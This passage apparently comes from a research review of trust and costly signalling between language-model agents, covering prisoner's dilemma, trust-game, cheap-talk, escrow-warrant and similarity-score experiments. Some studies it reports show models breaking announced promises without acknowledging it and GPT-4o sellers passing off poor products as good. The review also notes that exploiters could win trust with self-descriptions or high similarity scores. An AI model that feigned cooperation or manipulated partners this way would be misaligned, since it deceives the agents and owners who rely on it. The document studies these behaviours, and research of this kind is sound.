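| "Rational" variant | 100% | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| "Moral" variant | 98% | 89% | 99% | 88% |

GPT-4o usually cooperated, and the payoffs hardly changed how often it did. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma least favourable to cooperation, mutual cooperation was worth 45 points, defecting against a cooperator 90, mutual defection 15 and cooperating with a defector 10. GPT-4o estimated that 63% of partners would answer cooperation with cooperation and that 32% would cooperate even after a defection. By those estimates, cooperating first would earn 32 points on average and defecting first would earn 39, yet the model cooperated first 94% of the time. People did so 18% of the time in that version and 43% in the most favourable one. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may follow a rule of cooperating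 whenever it can.

The "rational" variant always cooperated when it moved first, but in the prisoner's dilemma it never returned a partner's cooperation. A partner that saw only its first move would have taken it for a cooperator. It had nothing to gain from appearing cooperative, since each game was played only once. Lu and colleagues suspect that the behaviour came from their training data, which included many cases where cooperating first was the selfish choice. The model seems to have learned to cooperate first everywhere, even when its stated expectations favoured defecting.

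The cause makes no difference to the partner. The value of a first move as evidence depends on which exploiters the partner is likely to meet. Suppose 40% of agents are ordinary GPT-4o and the rest are the "rational" variant. By Bayes' rule, a cooperative first move lowers the probability that the agent is ordinary GPT-4o from 0.40 to 0.39. If the rest are instead o3-mini or o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models that almost never cooperated in either role, the same move raises that probability nearly to 1.

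The researchers capped answers at 20 characters, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing before it chose. This limits what the experiment shows about deployed agents.

### Stated trust and money

Asking an agent whether it trusts the other side would be a poor way to predict what it does with its money. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, July 2025) tested 24 ways of winning the trust of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In some, another copy of the same model made small talk with it for three turns. In others, the model got a prewritten friendly conversation, or a system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before any conversation) that described the other agent as, for example, a trusted confidant.

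The model then answered an 18-question psychological questionnaire about trust, or decided how much money to put at risk in 12 games, each played with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. With no preparation, the three models committed an average of 71% of the $10 budget and 60% of the $100,000 budget. One model's share dropped from 58% to 33%, while another's stayed at 75%.

Small talk made the models express more faith in their partner, but it didn't reliably make them invest more. Across the 24 methods, Buyl and colleagues found that those that raised stated faith most tended to raise investment least at $1,000 (rank correlation −0.54). The correlation was close to zero at $10 and $100,000, so it is safer to conclude that stated faith doesn't predict investment than that it predicts lower investment. In one case, small talk combined with the "trusted confidant" prompt raised stated faith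 by 12 percentage points and cut investment at the highest stakes by 13.

System prompts without small talk raised investment more. The single line "You are talking to another LLM" alone raised it by 12.5 points at $10 and by 11.7 at $1,000, about as much as prompts that described a long friendship. The researchers conclude that models need to know of a specific relationship before they trust another AI. That conclusion fits their tests of how easily one model could persuade another, but not these investment results.

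Some of the 12 games involve a gift or a loan at interest, so they measure something other than trust. The partner also never had to repay, so the study covers only half of the exchange.

### How much comes back

An agent that goes first must also consider how much its partner will return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied 20 models in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, using a trust game in which the first player can send up to $10 and the second player receives triple the amount sent.

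The researchers gave each model the results of five earlier pairs and had it predict what share a new second player would return. They used this prediction to generate five new results, gave those to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Five results carry little information, so the predictions gradually come to reflect the model's own expectations instead of the starting results. The researchers ran 270 of these chains for each model.

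In experiments with people, second players return 37% on average. First players break even at one third, so they gain about 12%. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human figures, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns. Predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate values, as if for two kinds of player.

These figures measure what a model expects of others, so they are closer to prior trust than to the model's own type. Yan and colleagues also treat them as a guide to the model's own repayment, and tested this by putting GPT-4.1 in the second player's role. Its expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with what it returned. But predictions based on average human behaviour also reached 0.82, and a method that started with no expectations reached 0.79. This is therefore weak evidence that a model repays what it expects others to repay.

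GPT-4.1's predictions also changed with the description of the first player. Its average expected return ranged from 30%, an 11% loss for the first player, to 45%, a 34% gain. Describing the first player as kind raised the expected return by 16 percentage points, while describing it as competent but not kind raised it by only 2. If models react the same way to self-descriptions, an agent could improve the return on its first move by calling itself kind.

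### Low bids sent on instruction

Unlike the previous games, the one in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) lets an agent use a first move to start a longer relationship. Two agents bid for a resource over ten rounds. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays its full bid. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, selfish play leads both to bid 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the resource, and its profit rises to 0.9.

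An agent that lowers its bid to 0.1 first has no guarantee that its partner will follow. If the partner stays at 0.5, the low bidder's profit falls to 0.23 and the partner's rises to 1.17. Agents running on Google's Gemini Pro took this risk and answered low bids with low bids. In the three trials shown, they moved towards the outcome with the highest joint profit.

But the researchers had told them how to do it in the prompt. They explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a very low bid to "signal your intent to cooperate", and advised the agents to match low bids and punish exploitation. When they instead told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled on the selfish bids. The low bids show that Gemini Pro can carry out a signalling strategy someone else has written, but they are weak evidence that it would choose one itself or that it prefers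 cooperation to exploitation.

Yao and colleagues also describe a game in which two agents choose how much to produce and higher output lowers the price for both. Both began at 5 units and earned 25 each. One then cut its output to 4, which cost it 1 in profit and gave its partner 5 more. The partner soon followed, and by round five both produced 3.75 units and earned about 28. When the researchers made the partner overproduce, the agent retaliated, then returned to 3.75 once the partner had cut back. A small first concession is supposed to work this way, but it is less clear how much of this the model would do unprompted, because agents told only to maximise profit over many rounds changed their output slowly.

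The cooperation also faded before the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine, and selfish play returned in the last round. In games with more than two agents, cooperation developed only if each agent could see what every other agent had done. When they saw only the total, a concession couldn't earn trust because nobody could tell who had made it. Their behaviour became erratic, although the total was all they needed to calculate their profits.

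### When agents stop checking

Agents that work together repeatedly can learn about each other from the work itself. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with a survival game. Each of four agents knows the answer to one of four puzzles, and they escape together if one of them volunteers the correct four-part password. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. Instead of volunteering, an agent can pass or spend one of its four coins to check a teammate by viewing and solving that teammate's puzzle. Survivors keep their remaining coins.

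Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when its answers were wrong. Chen compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games, so any drop in checking relative to the copy reflects what the model learned from its teammate's record rather than its general caution.

| Checks per game | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in first game only |
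|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% with a reliable teammate. GPT-5.4-mini cut them less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. When the teammate made one mistake in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often over the following ten games as it did without memory. Opus and GPT-5.1 still cut their checks, but by less than they did with a reliable teammate, and Sonnet checked as little as if the mistake had never happened.

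Mistakes could also undo trust that had already formed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong twice, Opus went from 1.33 checks a game to 2.51 and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87. The models differed in whom they checked. After a mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate responsible, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks over the whole team.

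Trust took longer to recover than to build, and Chen reports that recovery depended on the timing of the mistakes. After two mistakes in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the agent that made them, but only 24% when the same two mistakes were four games apart. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, and when the two consecutive mistakes came in the middle of the series, only 27% of Opus's checks went to that agent. A bad start therefore affected which agent the models checked more than how much they checked.

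Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust, had the lowest score under every pattern of mistakes. With a teammate that was always right, its agents ended with 0.86 coins on average, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1. The cost of checking explains only part of the gap. Its three agents made 5.69 checks a game between them, which would have left each with about 2.1 coins if all had survived. But they also kept checking when they could have volunteered. In the games with mistakes, they survived only 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered.

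This game penalizes delay, so constant checking might do better where a wrong decision does more harm than a late one. The model may also have hesitated for reasons unrelated to trust. Chen's samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

The game also tests trust in a teammate's ability rather than its intentions. The scripted agent made errors, but it had nothing to gain from them, and everyone wanted the same password.

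### Providers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 51,906 trials. The cooperation rates come from ten games, most of which lasted ten rounds, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models knew the number of rounds and saw the full history.

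Models differed little in how well they coordinated or competed, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows three contrasting cases.

| Cooperation rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| First round | 99–100% | 86.9% | Below 2.7% |
| Last round | 56.9% | 0% | Below 2.7% |
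| After the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

A cooperative first move almost completely rules out GPT-5 Nano, but it hardly distinguishes Opus 4.6 from Gemini 3 Pro. If a partner is equally likely to be either one, seeing it cooperate in the first round raises the probability that it is Opus only from 50% to 53%. The two differ most in the last round, when the other player can no longer punish a defection.

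Affonso reads Gemini's pattern as the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a selfish player cooperates until the end approaches. Gemini's written reasoning fits this, as it mentions trust and reputation until round nine, then strategy and defection. Opus may cooperate at the end because its training made cooperation a goal in itself, but Affonso can't rule out that it fails to reason backwards from the last round.

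Cooperation fell across three generations of OpenAI's mini models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while it rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. A firm that upgrades its agent could therefore turn a partner that usually reciprocates into one that rarely does, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

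Stronger models don't consistently cooperate less. Cooperation fell from GPT-4o to o3-mini and o4-mini, and across OpenAI's mini models, but Google's trend contradicts this pattern. Affonso also found that larger models cooperate more than smaller ones in the same generation. Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Anthropic's four cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, compared with about 40% for Anthropic's small Haiku models.

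The models faced different opponents, which weakens the comparison by size. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once in each combination. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will score higher against tit-for-tat than against GPT-5 Nano, so part of the gap between Haiku and Opus may come from the difference in opponents. This problem doesn't affect the trends among OpenAI's mini models and Google's Flash models, which were all among the sixteen.

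Affonso also finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. Knowing the developer would help a partner, but only for some developers, because cooperation rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. All the developers have since released newer models.

### What a first act reveals about a prompted agent

Even a partner that knows which model it faces doesn't know the agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated at least 69% of the time in Affonso's games, where the prompt gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice. It nearly always defected in *CoopEval*'s single-round games, where the researchers told it to maximise its own points. The two studies also differ in the number of rounds, so the gap can't all be attributed to the instruction. Affonso planned to vary the goals and personalities in the prompts but didn't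 do so at scale, so it is unclear how far the differences between models would persist under an owner's instructions.

Instructions don't always work as their author intends, either. When Lu and colleagues added a description of GPT-4o as purely self-interested to its instructions, it still cooperated at high rates. When they gave it the exact instructions from the experiment with people, it kept cooperating even after its partner had defected, which it had almost never done under their adapted version of those instructions. An owner that wants an agent that exploits others may get one that cooperates, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

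A first delivery therefore shows only what a particular model does under its current instructions at this point in the exchange. It makes some combinations of model and prompt very unlikely, such as GPT-5 Nano with no special instructions. It can't show whether the agent delivered because its model tends to, because its owner told it to build a partnership, or because its owner told it to deliver small jobs and keep the first large one. The data agent doesn't need to distinguish between the first two, since both may repay, but it does need to recognise the third.

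Repayment by the translation agent would be better evidence when no further deal is expected, just as the last round was better evidence about Opus and Gemini. But the data agent has to take the risk before it can see that evidence. What the data agent learns could help the translation agent's next partner, if that partner hears about it and the translation agent's owner hasn't rewritten its prompt since.

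## Whether language-model agents tell costly signals from free ones

An unsecured first act helps the data agent only if the agent interprets it correctly. If the agent trusts every partner that makes a friendly gesture, exploiters will make the least costly one, and cooperators will have no reason to make a costlier one. Signalling theory assumes that the receiver considers how costly the act would have been for an exploiter. Most experiments with language models compare a signal with no signal, so it takes care to tell whether the agents responded to the signal's cost or only to its presence.

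### Free messages

When two parties' interests diverge, theory predicts *babbling*, in which senders write whatever suits them and receivers ignore it. People don't always behave this way. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites some experiments where receivers believed biased messages too readily and others where they were too cautious.

Partners have good reason to be cautious about what language models say they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public announcements in games such as sharing a fishing ground or contributing to a common pot. Each model saw the others' announcements and then chose its real action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were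 breaking a promise. The figure may be high because the models hadn't chosen the announcements themselves, and some departures helped everyone. Still, the agents in Wyse and colleagues' board game also failed to keep many promises they had made themselves.

Free messages can still change what models do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 games between copies of four small open models. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In half of the games, each agent sent the other one sentence before every round. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

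| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% |
| Average | 59% | 82% |

In theory, such messages should have no effect in a single round, though they may help two agents settle on cooperation over a series of rounds with no known end. But messages had a similar effect in the harmony game, where they raised cooperation from 70% to 90%. Cooperating is the best choice in that game whatever the partner does, so an agent has nothing useful to learn from its partner.

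Without messages, 80% of Qwen agents and 86% of Granite agents changed their action after every round of the prisoner's dilemma. Across all models and games, agents changed their action between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. Much of the extra cooperation with messages may therefore have come from models that stopped alternating rather than from greater trust in the partner.

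Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, replaced the latest message with a different text, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. One replacement began "The sky is blue. Grass is green." The table shows how much each text reduced switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the text increased switching.

| | Partner's real message | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's message |
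|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.9 | 7.4 | −8.2 |
| Falcon | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.4 |
| Granite | −0.8 | 2.4 | −10.9 |

Every model played more steadily after a real message than after nonsense attributed to its partner, so the content mattered. But irrelevant text steadied Falcon as much as a real message did. Qwen was just as steady (13.1 points) when the researchers showed it its own message as if its partner had written it, so it evidently responded to what its partner appeared to say, regardless of who wrote it.

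The models' responses to messages also depended on what the partner had just done. When the partner had just cooperated, a selfish message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than a friendly one did. When the partner had just defected, a selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch than a friendly one did. An agent that compares a partner's messages with its actions has some protection against empty promises, though these replays measured steadiness rather than trust.

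*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) more cleanly separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving a message at all. In some of its 26,880 games, agents could send each other only ten numbers, with no agreed meaning. In others, agents saw computer-generated random numbers in the same format. In single-round games, agents' choices depended on the numbers another agent had written but not on the random ones. The effect on cooperation varied by model with no clear pattern. When at least one agent was instructed to be selfish, meaningful messages tended to reduce cooperation.

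These messages were all free to send, so the experiments show that a message's content can influence a model, but they don't show whether the model would give more weight to a costly message.

### A channel that worked before anyone read it

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a version of the security dilemma. In each period, both agents chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The agents did not know how many periods there would be. In one version, they could write to a public log, which both could read from the next period onwards. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each version.

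| Games out of 80 | No channel | Public channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in an attack | 52 | 34 |
| Attack came in the first period | 51 | 33 |
| One agent attacked | 25 | 27 |
| Both agents attacked | 27 | 7 |

With the channel, 18 fewer games ended in an attack. The whole drop came in the first period, before any agent had read a message, so neither the content nor the cost of the messages can explain it. The act of writing can't explain it either, because agents in the version without a channel also wrote a message, which nobody else saw.

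An agent might reasonably hold back because it expects that it can talk later and thinks its partner will reason the same way. Or the prompt's mention of public messages may have made cooperation seem the expected behaviour. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The effect varied widely between models. The attack rate fell by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 40 for Gemini, but only 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never attacked in either version.

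Doing nothing in the first period is an unsecured first act, because it leaves the agent open to the worst outcome. The number of agents that never attacked rose from 81 without the channel to 119 with it. Their partners attacked 25 of the 81 (31%) and 27 of the 119 (23%), so restraint became somewhat safer but remained risky.

### Claims backed by a deposit

A claim is more credible if the sender loses money when it is false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o agents, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose to make good or poor products and could advertise either as good. Buyers learned the quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller.

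In one version, a seller could also attach a *warrant* to a product by putting a deposit in escrow. The deposit was $8 for a product the seller advertised as good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the warrant, and if the seller's claim about the product was false, the buyer received the deposit.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
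| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Does so under a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

An honest seller gets its deposit back, so a warrant costs it nothing. A seller that lies under a warrant expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, where p is the chance of a challenge. This is less than the $4 an honest seller earns if p is above one quarter. Lei and colleagues show that careful buyers could therefore separate the two kinds of seller by refusing any product that a seller advertises as good without a warrant, because only honest sellers would then attach warrants. In theory, free announcements would not separate them. The researchers propose a further test in which sellers also announce their plans to one another, and predict that behaviour will depend on the warrants and not on the announcements. They describe a protocol for this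 test but report no results.

They did compare markets with and without warrants, running each five times.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Good products sold as good | 216 | 365 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Poor products sold as poor | 95 | 83 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The market with warrants had much less deception than the one without, and both buyers and sellers were better off in it. But the buyers did not distinguish between sellers as the theory describes, because they bought every product on offer in both markets. This wasn't necessarily careless, since even without warrants about 83% of the products advertised as good were good, so buying one earned the buyer $2.60 on average.

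Cheats don't appear to have lost any deposits either. They made exactly $6 from each deceptive sale in the market with warrants, which is what a cheat earns when nobody successfully challenges it. Unless the reported profits leave out lost deposits, the cheats must have sold without warrants or the buyers must have failed to challenge them. When buyers accepted everything, a selfish seller could have skipped the warrant and kept cheating. Most sellers became more honest anyway, perhaps because they had read about a penalty in the rules.

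A penalty can deter cheating without anyone paying it, as Számadó and colleagues found for signals in general. But another comparison makes it harder to credit the deposit with reducing deception. In later runs, sellers could talk freely to each other, and the researchers began by posting bad news about fees, prices or debts. Without warrants, sellers in these markets made 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, fewer than the 14 in the earlier market with warrants and their $8 deposit. Both the talk and the bad news were new, so either could be responsible.

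Escrow is a form of enforcement, which the data agent and the translation agent don't have. Their closest equivalent to a warrant is an act that would leave an exploiter worse off even without punishment.

### Punishing someone else's selfishness

Paying to punish a stranger's selfishness could signal that the punisher is trustworthy. Jordan, Hoffman and two colleagues tested this with people in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). Cross, Haber and Yamins repeated the experiment with GPT-4o agents in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025).

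An observer watches a player keep $10 that it could have shared. The observer can then pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. Another participant, the chooser, learns what the observer did and then plays a trust game with the observer, in which the researchers triple any money the chooser sends.

In the first versions, the agents had no individual personalities and every sender punished, so punishment couldn't be used to predict which of them would repay. Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a background and asked it to describe its approach to fairness and to maximising its own payoff. After that, some agents punished and others didn't. In one version, they also prompted agents to consider what kind of person their partner was.

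| Average share of the money | People | Agents prompted to consider the partner | Agents without that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to observers that punished | 62% | 50% | 48% |
| Sent to observers that didn't | 45% | 41% | 48% |
| Returned by observers that punished | 45% | 55% | 59% |
| Returned by observers that didn't | 37% | 45% | 49% |

Punishers returned more in all three groups, so punishment was an informative signal. Agents without the extra prompt knew who had punished but still sent the same amount to observers who had punished and those who had not. The data agent could likewise see an unsecured delivery and conclude nothing from it unless it is instructed to think about the sender.

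The signal had limited practical value even for the agents that used it. Observers that hadn't punished still returned an average of 45% of the tripled money, or $1.35 for each dollar sent, so a chooser that wanted only to make money would have sent everything whether or not the observer had punished.

Punishing always cost $2, so the experiment doesn't show that choosers cared about the cost. They may just have liked an observer that objected to selfishness, and a free public rebuke might have earned as much trust. Because the cost is the same for every agent, punishing can distinguish trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones only if the trustworthy ones get more out of it, for instance because they care about fairness. The researchers built in such a link by giving each agent a personality that shaped both how it punished and how it repaid. More agents also punished when the chooser would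 find out (65%) than when it would not (49%).

### Scores that say two agents are alike

Cooperating with a close copy can make sense even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If two agents almost always make the same choice, an agent that cooperates can expect its partner to cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. The correlation is a reason to cooperate under *evidential decision theory* but not under *causal decision theory*, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

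Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, turned the evidential argument into a formula. Suppose both agents plan to defect, and b is the chance that the partner will switch to cooperating if the data agent does. With the two firms' payoffs, the data agent can expect 2b from switching and 1 from defecting, so switching is better when b is above one half.

They then told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and cooperated more as the score rose. These six reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and still always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

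The formula makes sense only if the score predicts what the partner will do in this game. To test whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score came from. Some scores supposedly came from answers to moral dilemmas or problems in decision theory, and others from coin tosses or rolls of a die. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored scores from random sequences, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to random scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some games after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

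The researchers warn that a score can become a "persuasive label". An exploiter gives up nothing by presenting a high score, and many models wouldn't ask what it measured. Letting the agents calculate the score themselves wouldn't be safe either. When models judged similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave high ratings even to models that had answered the same expert-level questions quite differently. Average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 1.02 with scores based on actual agreement on those questions to 1.62 with the models' own ratings. The higher ratings helped these pairs cooperate, but an exploiter could write explanations that earned a high rating and then defect.

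### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the size of a sender's sacrifice while keeping the rest of the signal the same. Yoder and Haynes did this with people by changing the stakes of the first round. An equivalent experiment with language models would vary the value of the first delivery, keep its form fixed, and use senders whose type the researchers know.

A test could use the two firms' exchange as the game, with prior trust set at 0.4. Only the value of the first job would change between trials. The partner would receive an identically worded notice of delivery each time, because text alone altered how the small models played. At this level of trust, delivering the first job separates trustworthy firms from untrustworthy ones only if that job is worth 0.8 to 2 times the second, so a first job worth 0.1 times the second should earn little trust.

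Changing the value alone would not be enough, because a receiver might trust large gifts just for being large. Some receivers should therefore learn that the sender's owner had idle capacity, so the delivery cost it nothing. The table shows how three kinds of receiver would then differ in how much they trust their partner after the first delivery.

| What the receiver responds to | Small job (0.1) | Large job (1) | Large job that cost the sender nothing |
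|---|---|---|---|
| That a delivery arrived | High | High | High |
| How large the delivery was | Low | High | High |
| What an exploiter would have given up | Low | High | Low |

The researchers should record both what the receiver says it believes and whether it delivers the second job, since Buyl and colleagues found that a model's stated faith in a partner doesn't predict how much it invests. They also need a version in which the sender can't go first. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of having the option for the effect of using it, as might have happened with the public channel in the security dilemma.

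Such an experiment would be no larger than those already done. It would test six sizes of first job, three levels of prior trust and three versions of the game. Playing 100 games for each combination would take 5,400 games per receiving model. One of the levels of trust should be 0.1, well below any that Yoder and Haynes tested.

The senders are harder to arrange. In the first stage, scripted deliveries would be enough to test how receivers interpret them. In the second, agents would decide whether to go first, so each would need to actually have the type it was assigned. Lu and colleagues found with GPT-4o that a prompt isn't reliable enough to ensure this. Training worked better, and researchers could check the result by seeing whether an agent repays in a last round.

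Lu and colleagues' "rational" variant always cooperated first. Testing whether a signal separates cooperators from exploiters requires exploiters that weigh what they would lose by cooperating first.
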